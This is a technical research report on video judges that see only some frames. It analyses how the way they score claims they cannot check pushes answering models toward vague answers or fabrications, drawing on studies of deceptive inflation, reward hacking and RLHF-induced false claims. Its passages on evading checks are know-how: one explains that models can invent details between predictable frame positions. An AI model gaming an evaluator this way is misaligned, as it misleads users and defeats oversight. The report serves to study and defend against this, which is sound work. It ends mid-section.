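# Video judges that cannot check claims about footage they did not see, and whether this rewards vague answers

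## How a video judge comes to score claims it cannot check

Video-language models take in footage and a written prompt and return text, such as an answer, a summary or a description of events. That text is hard to grade because most open-ended questions about a video have many acceptable answers, and human graders are slow and expensive. Developers therefore hand much of the grading to a second model, the judge. It receives the prompt, some of the footage and the text from the first model (the answering model), and it returns a score or a preference. *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026), a benchmark for judges of very long video, describes how these verdicts are used to rank models against one another and to steer training, where a wrong verdict changes what the answering model learns to say.

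A judge that sees only some of the footage can have to score claims about moments it did not see. Suppose the answering model writes of an hour-long office recording that "a woman in a red coat takes the blue folder at 41:10", and the action lasts three seconds. If none of the judge's frames come from those three seconds, it still has to return a score.

### What happens to the scores

A common way to train on a judge's scores is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The answering model samples several answers to one prompt, each answer gets a reward r, and the method converts the rewards into advantages:

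advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Luo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Drifts*, sampled eight answers per question. If one of the eight earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the advantage is about 2.6 for that answer and about −0.4 for each of the others. Adding the same bonus to all eight rewards doesn't change these advantages. A judge's scores can therefore be too high or too low overall without much consequence, so long as it scores the right answers to a question above the wrong ones.

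In many systems the judge's score is only part of the reward. *Video-FLAIR* (2026) uses a judge to rate how well each reasoning trace fits the footage, but a term for the correct final answer dominates the total. Luo and colleagues add a bonus of 0.3 for reasoning that cites visual evidence, but only when the final answer is correct. This safeguard requires an answer key, and they say their method works best on closed tasks such as multiple choice. They leave free-form answers to future work, though these give a model the most room to choose between a specific statement and a vague one.

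Scores can also be turned into preference pairs. In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) drew six answers to each of 20,000 prompts and had a judge score them from 1 to 5. They then paired an answer scoring 3 or more with one scoring below 3, which left about 17,000 pairs. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the model before training. DPO does not use the size of the score gap, so a 3 paired with a 2 counts as much as a 5 paired with a 1.

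The simplest use doesn't require training the answering model. The model writes several answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

### One number or a written verdict

In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) divide judges of images and video into two families. A discriminative judge outputs a single number. Its builders add a scoring layer to a video-language model and train the model on pairs of answers with the loss −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the preferred answer's score, r₂ is the rejected answer's score, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as r₁ − r₂ grows. A generative judge writes its verdict in words, often after some reasoning.

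Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, built a discriminative judge and a generative judge from the same eight-billion-parameter model. The discriminative judge, VideoDRM, gives each answer a numerical score on its own, and picks the better of two answers 64% of the time on their benchmark. The generative judge, VideoGRM, reads two answers together, reasons in writing and names the better one. However, whether a judge is discriminative or generative does not determine whether it evaluates answers separately or together. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoJudge*, trained generative judges both to rate a single answer from 1 to 5 and to choose between two. Yang and colleagues' discriminative judge reads all the candidates in one pass and scores them side by side.

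Comparing two answers helps a video judge when the frames it saw show which one is right. If the answers differ only about what happened at 41:10, and the judge saw no frame from that moment, comparing them gives it no evidence about which is right.

Neither discriminative nor generative judges have an obvious way to answer "cannot tell". A low score from a discriminative judge may mean that the frames contradict the claim or only that they don't show what it describes. A generative judge can at least write that it lacks the evidence, but the comparison prompt that Wei and colleagues gave to general-purpose models requires a final answer of "1" or "2". The training data also reward choosing without evidence, because Wei and colleagues labelled an answer as preferred when it matched the known correct answer, whether or not the sampled frames showed the deciding moment. When the frames did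 not show that moment, the judge could find the correct answer only from context, plausibility or style, but it still got credit for preferring it.

### How much of an hour the judge receives

Developers cap the number of frames a video judge sees because frames take a lot of computation to process. In *VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one frame takes up roughly 500 tokens of the judge's input, more than a whole segment of its written reasoning. Yang and colleagues add that a judge scoring answers one at a time has to process the same video again for each answer.

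If a judge sees N frames spread evenly over a video of T seconds, the gap between frames is T/N seconds. An event shorter than the gap contains a frame with probability equal to its length divided by the gap, assuming it is equally likely to start at any point in the gap. A longer event always contains one. This probability is the judge's coverage of the event.

VideoDRM takes two frames per second up to a maximum of 180, a limit it reaches after 90 seconds of video. Spread over an hour, 180 frames stand 20 seconds apart. A three-second event then has a 3/20 chance of containing a frame, or 15%. The same sum for other budgets, again for an hour of video:

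| Frame budget | Gap between frames | Chance of catching a 3-second event |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (GPT-5.2 as a judge in Wei and colleagues' tests) | 225 s | 1.3% |
| 60 (VideoJudge in training) | 60 s | 5% |
| 180 (VideoDRM; VideoJudge in evaluation) | 20 s | 15% |
| 240 (highest cap in Wei and colleagues' tests) | 15 s | 20% |

Islam and Song gave their judges 128 frames for collections of about 100 hours. Spaced evenly, that is one frame every 47 minutes.

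The 15% is an average over possible positions of the event. In any one recording, the sampled frames either include the event or miss it. If VideoDRM's first frame comes at 0:00, the frames nearest the folder incident are at 41:00 and 41:20, and the judge sees none of the three seconds the incident lasts. Sampling at different times could capture at most one frame of it, because the frames are 20 seconds apart. A single still of a woman with her hand on a folder would not show whether she is picking it up or putting it down.

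Longer events are more likely to include a sampled frame. *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (2026) reports that frames sampled every ten seconds fell within about 61% of the annotated events in two collections of crime and violence footage. At that rate, a three-second event has a 30% chance of including a sampled frame.

The number of frames is also a poor guide to coverage unless their positions are known. *EvOrderBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell the order of two events, uses sets of four frames from stretches of video with a median length of 17 seconds. In one set, the frames are about five seconds apart. In another, two frames are near each end, so both events can begin and finish in the unsampled middle.

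An obvious remedy is to choose frames by relevance. Islam and Song ranked 30-second chunks of video by their similarity to the question and took two frames from each of the top 64, but their best retriever found the right segments only 37.9% of the time. The search also uses the question, not the answer being judged. A search based on "What happens in the office that afternoon?" would not target a folder or a red coat that an answer might mention.

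A judge can also misread frames it has. In *Moment-Video* (2026), a test of very brief events, 64 evenly spaced frames captured 582 of 609 events, and two methods that selected frames by relevance captured fewer. On 43 questions, three current open models received every frame of the source video and still answered only 9, 5 and 13 correctly. Coverage figures therefore overstate how much a judge notices, because it will miss some of the moments its frames contain.

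### Supported, contradicted, undetermined

Suppose the judge has the frames from 41:00 and 41:20, and consider what they might contain.

A claim is *supported* when the frames show it to be true. For the red-coat claim this would take a frame from inside the incident, with the woman lifting the folder off the desk. A claim is *contradicted* when the frames show it to be false. A frame of a man in a grey jacket carrying off the folder at 41:11 would do that. So, more or less, would a frame from 41:20 with the folder still lying where it was, which means that a judge can sometimes refute a claim about a moment it never received. (Someone could have taken the folder and put it back within seven seconds, but that is a stretch.)

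A claim is *undetermined* when the frames neither confirm nor contradict it. Suppose the blue folder lies on the desk at 41:00 and the desk is bare at 41:20, with nobody in either frame. The frames show that the folder has gone, but not who took it, what that person was wearing or exactly when it was taken. A frame from 38:40 in which a woman in a red coat walks through the door would make the claim that she took it more plausible without settling it.

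"Undetermined" describes the relation between a claim and a set of frames. The claim itself is still true or false of the video. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026), human annotators first decided whether each statement was true. They then looked at the exact 48, 64 or 80 frames that the tested models had received and marked the evidence as visible, not visible or unclear. Without this second step, nobody could tell whether a judge gave a true claim a low score because it missed evidence in the frames or because the frames contained none.

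The red-coat sentence also combines several claims: that the person was a woman, that she wore a red coat, that she took a blue folder, and that she did so at a certain time. The frames in the example support the claim that a blue folder disappeared, but they neither confirm nor rule out the rest. A judge that gives the whole sentence one score has to combine the supported and undetermined parts somehow.

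### Generic, hedged and abstaining answers

An answering model can commit to less than the full claim in several ways, and they differ in what they give up.

| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Specific | A woman in a red coat takes the blue folder at 41:10. |
| Generic | People move around an office and handle papers. |
| Hedged | A woman in a red coat possibly takes the blue folder at 41:10. |
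| Abstaining | The available footage does not show who took the folder. |

The generic answer replaces the claim with a much weaker one. Almost any frame of people at their desks supports it, and it would be true of many office videos, so someone looking for the folder learns nothing from it.

The hedged answer includes the same woman, coat and folder as the specific one, but with less commitment. A reader can still go to 41:10 and check it. The same frames are relevant to both claims, so the frames from 41:00 and 41:20 leave the content of the hedged claim just as undetermined. Whoever writes the scoring rule has to decide how much credit "possibly" should earn if the event happened, and how much it should excuse if the event did not.

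When the answering model abstains, it makes a claim about the evidence, not about the office. Whether that claim is correct depends on the frames the answering model had, so the judge cannot use its own frames to check the claim unless both models received the same ones.

Another possible answer, "Someone removes the blue folder between 41:00 and 41:20," fits none of these labels well. It keeps everything the two frames show and omits the details they leave open. It is less specific than the original but far from generic, and it is probably the best answer for a model that has only those two frames.

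A machine can easily tell a direct answer from an uncertain guess or an abstention. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) tests models on partial evidence. Its prompt asks for a direct answer when the evidence suffices, an openly uncertain guess when it supports only a guess, and otherwise the reply "Cannot be determined from the video." A judge that read only the text of the responses agreed with a human on the type of response in 195 of 200 cases. It is harder to establish whether a model's caution was warranted, which depends on the frames that model received.

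### Who receives which footage

**Both models receive the same frames.** In this layout, the answering model also has only the frames at 41:00 and 41:20, so the red-coat claim is a guess. It may be correct, but nothing in those frames supports a woman in a red coat over a man in a grey jacket. Caution is right here, and a judge that marks the claim down for lack of support is not penalizing the answering model for reporting something in its evidence. *Sparse Evidence Can Suffice* (2026) deliberately uses this layout to detect misinformation in videos. One model searches for evidence, and a verifier decides the case using only what the search found. The searching model's reward includes a term for how much relevant evidence it covered, which encourages it to search further.

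**The answering model receives more.** This layout has become easier to create by accident. Google's documentation for its Gemini models lists a default of one frame per second, twenty times as dense as VideoDRM's sampling of an hour, and warns that even this rate may miss details in rapid motion. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, September 2026) announced a mode in which the model searches the timeline itself and reloads chosen windows at a higher frame rate. Such a model could notice the missing folder, load the twenty seconds around 41:10 and find the woman in the red coat. Its specific claim would then describe what the footage shows. But if a developer graded that answer with a judge fixed at 180 frames, the judge would have only the frames at 41:00 and 41:20 to go on, and could not distinguish the claim from the guess in the shared-frames layout.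 The cautious answers now lose information, because the hedge understates what the model found, the generic answer omits it, and the abstention is false.

**The judge receives more.** VR-Thinker starts with eight frames and can request others when evidence is missing or two candidates seem nearly tied. It rates model-generated videos, not answers about footage, but it shows how a judge can obtain more frames. A judge may also simply have a larger frame budget than the answering model. Luo and colleagues trained their answering model on at most 16 frames per video, and a judge like VideoDRM could take eleven times as many. The answering model is again guessing when it makes the red-coat claim, but now the judge may be able to check it. A correct guess earns the same credit as an observation, and an honest abstention can look like a failure to notice something in plain view.

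**The judge reads text in place of footage.** An early example is Zhang and colleagues' system, LLaVA-Hound-DPO. GPT-4V wrote a detailed caption from ten frames of each video, and ChatGPT then scored answers using the question, a reference answer and that caption. ChatGPT could check a detail only if it appeared in one of the ten frames and in the caption. Zhang and colleagues compared these scores with those GPT-4V gave directly from frames. The correlation was a moderate 0.47, and the two judges agreed on the better answer in just over 70% of pairs, excluding ties.

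Visual Evidence Reward, a method from Luo and colleagues, also uses a judge that cannot see the video, the text model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The judge receives the answering model's reasoning and a short description of the visual evidence, and it returns 1 if the reasoning uses that evidence and 0 if it does not. A larger video model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote the description beforehand, with the correct answer in its prompt. If the question was who took the folder, the description will probably mention the woman and perhaps her coat. If the reasoning includes a true detail that the description omits, such as the time, that detail neither raises nor lowers the reward.

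Many benchmarks still use text-only judges. The judge in *Kairos* (2026) receives the question, a reference answer and the candidate answer, but no video or audio. *MMOU* (2026) adds a caption. This works well when the reference contains the detail at issue. If the reference says only that "someone takes a folder", the judge cannot check a claim that the person wore a red coat, even if the footage plainly shows it. Waheed and colleagues found that text-only judges working from detailed descriptions did worse than judges that received frames, which suggests that descriptions lose information a judge needs. A judge with only a caption also cannot tell whether the answering model had the frames from 41:10 or made up the coat.

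## Theory: which answer earns the higher expected reward

Whether missing frames push an answering model towards vague answers depends largely on how the judge scores undetermined claims. The arithmetic below shows how, in a simplified case where an answer is one claim with one score. It is this report's own illustration, not a published result.

### One claim, four scores

The judge gives +1 to a claim that its frames support and −1 to a claim that they contradict. If the frames do neither, the claim is undetermined and gets the default credit, u. A generic answer gets a fixed score, v, because almost any frame supports it.

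Let c be the judge's coverage of the moment in question and p the probability that the specific claim is true. With probability c the frames settle the matter, and the claim earns +1 if true and −1 if false, which averages 2p − 1. Otherwise it earns u. So:

expected reward of a specific claim = c(2p − 1) + (1 − c)u

For the judge that sees 180 frames from an hour of video, a three-second event gives c = 0.15. In this example, the answering model watched the footage closely and is right nine times in ten (p = 0.9), and v is 0.3. A fabrication is a specific claim with p = 0.

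| Default credit u | Specific claim, p = 0.9 | Fabrication | Generic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (strict) | −0.73 | −1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.12 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 1 (permissive) | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Under the strict default, a model that is right 90% of the time loses 0.73 per claim on average, and the generic answer scores more than one point higher. Under the permissive default, that model beats the generic answer, but so does a model that invents details. A model that makes up the woman, the coat and the folder earns 0.70, more than twice what it would get for the generic answer.

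Both problems arise because the judge gives the same u to true and false claims about moments it did not see. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a set of behaviours that receive the same score an equivalence class. Their example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument that a flawed evaluator scores equally.

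### How narrow the workable range is

Of the four defaults in the table, only u = 0.4 ranks the answers properly, with the probably true claim first, the generic answer second and the fabrication last. For the claim to beat the generic answer, u must exceed (v − c(2p − 1))/(1 − c), which is 0.18/0.85, or about 0.21. For the fabrication to lose to it, u must stay below (v + c)/(1 − c), which is 0.45/0.85, or about 0.53. Subtracting one bound from the other gives the width of the window:

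width = 2pc/(1 − c)

Here that is 0.32. Raising the default u raises the expected reward of true claims and fabrications by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 2pc, or 0.27. The default only changes how specific claims score against the generic answer, and the judge needs coverage to tell true claims from invented ones.

With p and v unchanged, the window at other coverages is:

| Coverage | Lowest workable u | Highest workable u | Width |
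|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 0.293 | 0.318 | 0.024 |
| 5% | 0.274 | 0.368 | 0.095 |
| 15% | 0.212 | 0.529 | 0.318 |
| 20% | 0.175 | 0.625 | 0.450 |

As coverage falls to zero, the window narrows to the single value u = v. A developer would have to know v almost exactly to set u within a window 0.024 wide, and v probably differs between questions.

The window is also lenient, because it only rules out claims that are certainly false. At u = 0.25, a specific claim must be true at least 79% of the time to earn a higher expected reward than the generic answer. At u = 0.4, the threshold falls to 37%, so a model can earn more by guessing even when its guesses are wrong more often than right.

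Many developers would probably score "cannot tell" as zero. At 15% coverage, the generic answer would still earn more, by 0.30 to 0.12. To fix this without changing u, the developer would have to set v below 0.12 but above −0.15, since fabrications would outscore the generic answer if v were any lower. At 1.3% coverage, v would have to lie between −0.013 and 0.011.

The choice of default matters less as coverage increases. With these values of p and v, the permissive default ranks the three answers correctly once coverage passes 35%. The neutral default does so from about 38%, and the strict default from 72%.

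GRPO makes this problem worse because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group. Suppose that four of eight sampled answers state the same true claim, the other four are generic, and u is 0.25. The true claim earns 1 when the frames show the moment and 0.25 when they don't, while the generic answer earns 0.3 either way. After the division, the higher-scoring answers get an advantage of +1 and the lower-scoring ones get −1, whether the gap between them was 0.7 or 0.05. The true claim therefore gets +1 in the 15% of cases where the frames show the moment and −1 in the other 85%. Its average advantage is −0.70, even though its expected reward is 0.36 and the generic answer's is 0.3.

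When groups split like this and coverage is below one half, training makes true claims less likely if u is below v and fabrications more likely if u is above v. Only u = v avoids both, because all answers in a group then get the same reward when the judge missed the deciding moment, and the model learns nothing from that group. A version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation would keep the ranking by expected reward. DPO would not, because it ignores the size of score gaps.

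### Scoring only the claims the judge could check

A developer could avoid choosing u by leaving undetermined claims out of the average. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive reporting by tool-using agents, similarly calculates the deception rate over decisive judgments only, and separately reports the share of attempts that got a decisive judgment.

Under this rule, a specific claim that the judge checks scores 2p − 1 on average, or 0.8 in the running example, and a fabrication scores −1. These scores do not depend on coverage. The rule works like spot checks of expense claims, where a cheat cannot know which receipts the auditor will pull. It requires that true and false claims be equally likely to be checked.

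It leaves many answers without a score. At 15% coverage, the judge can check nothing in 85% of one-claim answers. If answers make ten claims each and the frames cover each claim independently, it can still check nothing in 20% of them. The developer can drop those answers from training, but giving them any fixed score reintroduces u.

The scores that remain are noisy. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) shows that detecting confidence inflated by an amount Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² checked outcomes. By its bound, about 150 checks are enough to detect that a model claiming 90% confidence is right only 70% of the time, with a 5% risk of error in either direction. At 15% coverage, getting 150 checks takes about 1,000 claims. A training run can supply that many, but the checks provide little information about any single answer.

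The rule fails if the frame positions are predictable. If the judge always sees the frames at 41:00 and 41:20, an answering model can describe those instants accurately and invent everything in between. Every checked claim is then true, and the average score is perfect. Training can produce this behavior even if the model never works out the schedule, because inventions at the sampled frames lower its reward and inventions between them do not.

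Random positions restore some risk, but little for brief events. Suppose an answer makes nine true claims about long events, which the judge always checks, and one fabricated claim about a three-second event. Full checking would lower its average score from 1 to 0.8. If the fabrication has 15% coverage, the expected average is 0.97. A developer who knew each claim's coverage, c, could correct for this by summing scores instead of averaging them and counting each checked claim as ±1/c. The expected penalty would then be the same as under full checking, but whether the judge happened to check the fabrication would change the total by 6.7 points. Weighting also cannot help where coverage is zero.

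### Why generic claims still win

The value v = 0.3 assumes that the judge marks generic answers down for saying little. If the judge treated them as ordinary supported claims, they would score +1, while a specific claim that is true 90% of the time would score 0.8 on average even if the judge checked it. For the specific claim to score higher in the original model, u would have to exceed 1.03, which is more credit than a supported claim gets.

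Text evaluation has the same weakness. A common metric splits a text into small claims and reports the share that a source supports. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Core* that models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements could easily pass 80% on such metrics without conveying any substantial knowledge. Repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would score 100%. The metric also counts every claim equally, however important it is. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), answers that got the key fact wrong scored low at first but recovered as they grew longer.

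Jiang and colleagues respond by removing repeated claims and weighting the rest by informativeness, measured as −log P, where P is the probability of the claim given statements that hold for anything in the domain, such as "this is a person". If "people are in an office" has a 95% chance of being true of an office recording, it carries 0.07 bits of information. A one-in-a-thousand claim about a red coat and a blue folder carries 10 bits. But their verifier checks claims against a knowledge source, not sampled frames. If a video judge applied the same weight to the default credit it gives claims it cannot check, a permissive default would reward an elaborate fabrication more than a plain one.

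Other developers lower v directly. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write formal specifications for programs. An empty condition such as "ensures true" always passes verification and can outscore a meaningful attempt that fails, so *SpecRL* gives empty specifications a reward of zero. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) makes v depend on the best of the model's sampled answers. A generic label for an image earns a reward only if that best answer is also generic, so the model isn't punished for lacking knowledge it never showed. This rule seems well suited to video, but it needs a known correct label to identify the best answer.

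### A calibrated judge has the same preference

A judge could report the probability that each claim is true given the frames it saw, instead of using a fixed default. Even if these probabilities were calibrated, so that 70% of the claims it scores at 0.7 are true, the judge would still score the generic answer higher.

"A woman in a red coat takes the blue folder at 41:10" implies "someone in the recording handles a folder", and a claim cannot be more probable than one it implies. A judge that scores claims only by how likely they are to be true must therefore score the weaker claim at least as high, however many frames it has.

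Missing frames widen the difference in score between the generic statement and the specific one. If the judge sees the incident, both score close to 1. If it does not, the generic statement still scores close to 1, but the specific one scores q, the probability that the judge assigns to unseen claims of that kind. With q = 0.5 and a 0.15 chance that the judge sees the incident, a true specific claim averages 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.58, and a fabricated one averages 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.43.

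Calibration has one advantage over a fixed default, which is that a judge that stays calibrated lowers q if the answering model starts to invent more of its details. To do this, the judge needs to know how the model behaves. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an evaluator who knows an assistant's policy and the rules of its environment can form calibrated beliefs about the world, even when the assistant withholds information. If the policy changes, knowing the starting policy and the update rule is enough. A judge that stays frozen while the answering model trains does not meet these conditions, because its q still reflects the model's earlier behavior.

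### What the arithmetic assumes

The model assumes that the judge reads its frames perfectly. If the judge correctly assesses only 80% of the claims its frames could confirm or refute, the gap between true claims and fabrications falls from 0.27 to 0.16. In *Moment-Video*, models had every frame and still got most answers wrong, which suggests that real gaps are even smaller.

It also gives true and false claims the same coverage, which is reasonable only for claims that name a time. One frame can support an untimed claim such as "a woman in a red coat takes the blue folder", but scattered frames can rarely refute it, because the event could have happened between any two of them. Under a neutral default, dropping "at 41:10" from a fabrication raises its expected reward from −0.15 to 0. Training on such scores therefore creates an incentive to be vague about when things happened, even in otherwise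 specific answers.

The model gives every undetermined claim the same credit, u. A real judge has no explicit setting for this credit, and the score it tends to give when its frames don't settle a claim may vary with how plausible or well written the claim is. The model also assumes that training finds the answer with the highest reward, which it may not if the answering model never samples that answer.

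### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove more general results in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, which studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the human evaluators see only part of a system's behaviour. In RLHF, people compare examples of that behaviour and training favours what they prefer.

Let s be everything that happened in one episode, G(s) its true value and O(s) what the evaluator observed. From the observation the evaluator forms a belief B, which assigns a probability to each episode that might lie behind it. The value the evaluator perceives is an average over those possibilities:

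G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over possible episodes s′

The true objective, J, is the average of G over the episodes a policy produces, and the observed objective, J_obs, is the average of G_obs over the same episodes. Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators comparing two episodes usually choose the one they perceive as better, with more errors when the two seem close. If the training system is built on the false assumption that the evaluators saw everything, then with unlimited comparisons it learns G_obs and trains the policy to maximize J_obs.

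In the small model, the default credit u represents this belief. A judge that gives an unseen claim a probability q of being true should score it q − (1 − q), so u = 2q − 1. The strict default means assuming that every unseen claim is false, and the permissive default means assuming that every one is true. The window for u from 0.21 to 0.53 corresponds to q between 61% and 76%.

Lang and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only a log. In one example, the agent can suppress error messages, so an evaluator who sees an empty log has to guess whether the agent skipped the installation or tried it, failed and hid the errors. If the evaluator is not suspicious enough, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. In the other example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on long, tedious logging. If the evaluator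 doubts that no message means success, RLHF teaches the agent to produce this log, although the evaluator would rather not read it.

They call these failures *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*, and define both through the evaluator's errors. An episode's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Compared with a reference policy:

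- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher and its J_obs is higher.
- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower and its J is lower.

Their central theorem compares a truly optimal policy with one that is optimal according to J_obs. It assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same episode always looks the same to the evaluator, and that neither policy is optimal by the other's standard. Under these assumptions, the policy that RLHF favours must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

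The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals J_obs − J. Switching from the truly optimal policy to the one RLHF favours raises J_obs and lowers J, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality, under which an inferior policy can look optimal only if the evaluation error in its favour makes up for the true value it loses.

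For video, the episode is the footage together with the answer, and the observation is the judge's frames together with the answer. The determinism condition holds if the frame positions are fixed, but not if they are random. However, the proof needs determinism only to show that learning from comparisons leads to J_obs. If the judge's average score is itself the training reward, training optimizes J_obs directly and the rest of the argument still holds.

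### What modelling the evaluator's beliefs can recover

Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J when the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, a case they call unrealistic. A more modest remedy is to give the training system the evaluator's beliefs after each observation and have it use them to interpret the feedback. If an evaluator praised a silent log because it seemed to show a clean installation, the system should credit clean installations rather than silence.

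They prove that feedback interpreted in this way determines the true values up to an added constant and a remainder they call the ambiguity. This consists of changes to the values that cancel out under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible observation, and so would never alter the feedback. In the example with hidden errors, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed messages, so feedback determines only the average value of the two cases. The example with the long log has no ambiguity, so the evaluator's values can be recovered in full. In such cases, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values.

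Lang and colleagues tried this on four small versions of the two examples. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four. The version that accounted for beliefs found the best policy in three, but the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained.

This remedy would help a video judge less than it might seem, because it recovers what the evaluator values. Lang and colleagues' training system has the full record of each episode and lacks only those values. A developer grading video answers usually lacks the record instead. The developer knows that a true claim about the folder is worth more than an invented one, but nobody has looked at the footage from 41:10, and knowing exactly why the judge gave an unseen claim 0.4 does not reveal who took the folder.

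Later work makes the approach easier to specify but doesn't remove this limit. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes evaluators' beliefs about features, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball, because people don't hold probabilities over entire histories. The training system doesn't need to know the evaluator's exact features. It can use a broader model if that model can represent every set of values and feedback that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré propose building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but their work is purely theoretical.

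Li and colleagues object that belief models need belief states specified by hand, which don't carry over to open-ended language. They add a monitor that reads the agent's whole record and reports deception, and a verifier that turns valid reports into penalties. With a perfect verifier, honest behaviour earns a higher expected reward than deception if the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains from evaluation error. In tests on small language models, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative.

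We can derive the same condition for a video judge that keeps the permissive default but deducts k points, instead of 1, for a contradicted claim. At 15% coverage, a fabrication has a lower expected reward than the generic answer once k exceeds 3.7. At 1.3% coverage, k has to exceed 51, and a single mistaken "contradicted" verdict would then also take k points from an honest answer. GRPO would also weaken the penalty, because in a group that holds only fabrications and generic answers, dividing by the spread of the rewards cancels the size of k.

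Li and colleagues' monitor can find deception because it receives the full record. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, also give the evaluator more information. They trained shopping assistants on feedback from simulated customers. When customers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their purchases fell. When customers first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television they bought had the resolution they wanted, both satisfaction and true value rose. The equivalent for a video judge would be seeing the footage from 41:10 before scoring.

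### Where vagueness fits

One of Lang and colleagues' abstract examples has the same structure as the choice between specific and generic answers, though they do not discuss generic answers themselves. An agent chooses among options that include a very good one and a very bad one, which the evaluator cannot tell apart. RLHF trains the agent to choose a mediocre option that the evaluator won't confuse with the bad one. If the good option is a true specific claim and the bad one is a fabrication, the mediocre option is the generic answer.

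By the formal definitions, vagueness can count as overjustification or deceptive inflation, depending on why it wins. Suppose a fully informed judge's scores are the true values, averaging 0.8 for specific claims and 0.3 for generic answers. Under the strict default, the judge scores the specific claims at −0.73 on average, underestimating them by 1.53. Switching to generic answers eliminates this underestimation but lowers the true value from 0.8 to 0.3, which meets the definition of overjustification. If the judge instead gives generic answers +1, it overestimates them by 0.7, and a model that switches to them also shows deceptive inflation.

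Neither name describes the behaviour well. Overjustification is meant for an agent that gives something up to show the evaluator more, like the doctoral student in Lang and colleagues' illustration who spends a whole meeting recounting last week's work. A generic answer removes the judge's error by giving the judge less to assess. It also need not create a false belief about the footage, since everything in it may be true. Whether it deceives depends on what the reader takes it to mean. *AgentDecept* counts equivocation as deception, but only in reports that materially mislead the user.

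Emmons and colleagues prove that even an assistant that shares the human's goals sometimes does best by giving a less informative observation, for example when the person makes more mistakes with complete information. This is another reason not to treat every loss of detail as a sign of bad incentives.

The theorem does not predict whether a model will invent claims, turn vague or do both when its evaluator can't check. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which a small Llama model acted as a shopping assistant and sometimes had no information about the feature a customer wanted. After RLHF aimed at customer satisfaction, the share of these cases in which it claimed the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%, and the share in which it said this was unknown fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. Over the same training, weasel words (vague qualifiers that avoid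 a firm statement) became 26.8% more frequent and empty rhetoric 39.8% more frequent. The test used text and simulated customers, not video, but it shows that fabrication and vagueness can grow together under a single reward.

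## Benchmarks of judges that lack the deciding footage

The number of frames a judge receives determines how likely it is to see a given moment, but only an experiment can show what the judge does when it misses that moment. Researchers usually test this with a benchmark of answer pairs. The judge receives a question, some frames and two answers, and its score is the share of pairs in which it picks the answer the benchmark's builders consider better. Random guessing normally scores 50%.

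PlaylistEval uses far more footage than earlier benchmarks of this kind, which rarely go beyond an hour. Islam and Song collected about 100 hours of YouTube video in each of seven domains, including drama, history and podcasts, and made 630 answer pairs from the footage.

### How PlaylistEval makes its pairs

Each question starts from two segments of video, up to 30 minutes long, in the same collection. Gemini-3-Flash takes both as input and writes a question that requires both to answer. The question describes people and objects only by their surroundings, so a judge has to find the scene to identify who or what the question is about. The model also writes a correct answer of about 235 words and cites the footage behind each claim.

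Gemini-3-Flash then rewrites the correct answer four times with increasingly serious errors, from a small visual change to an invented sequence of events. The errors concern only what a viewer can see, such as colours, positions, gestures and objects. Any two of the five versions can form a pair, so both answers may contain errors, and the judge has to pick the less faulty one. Other models check that the questions require the video and that a judge given both full segments can rank the faulty versions correctly. Islam and Song also dropped the pairs that two weaker judges both got right.

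Three human annotators rated each of 152 pairs, and 93.0% of their ratings matched the intended choice. They had much better evidence than the judges. Another model had picked out the key moments from the two relevant segments, and the interface highlighted the differences between the answers. This agreement shows that the intended choices are mostly right, but it doesn't show how well people would do with only the 128 frames a judge sees.

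### How the judges scored

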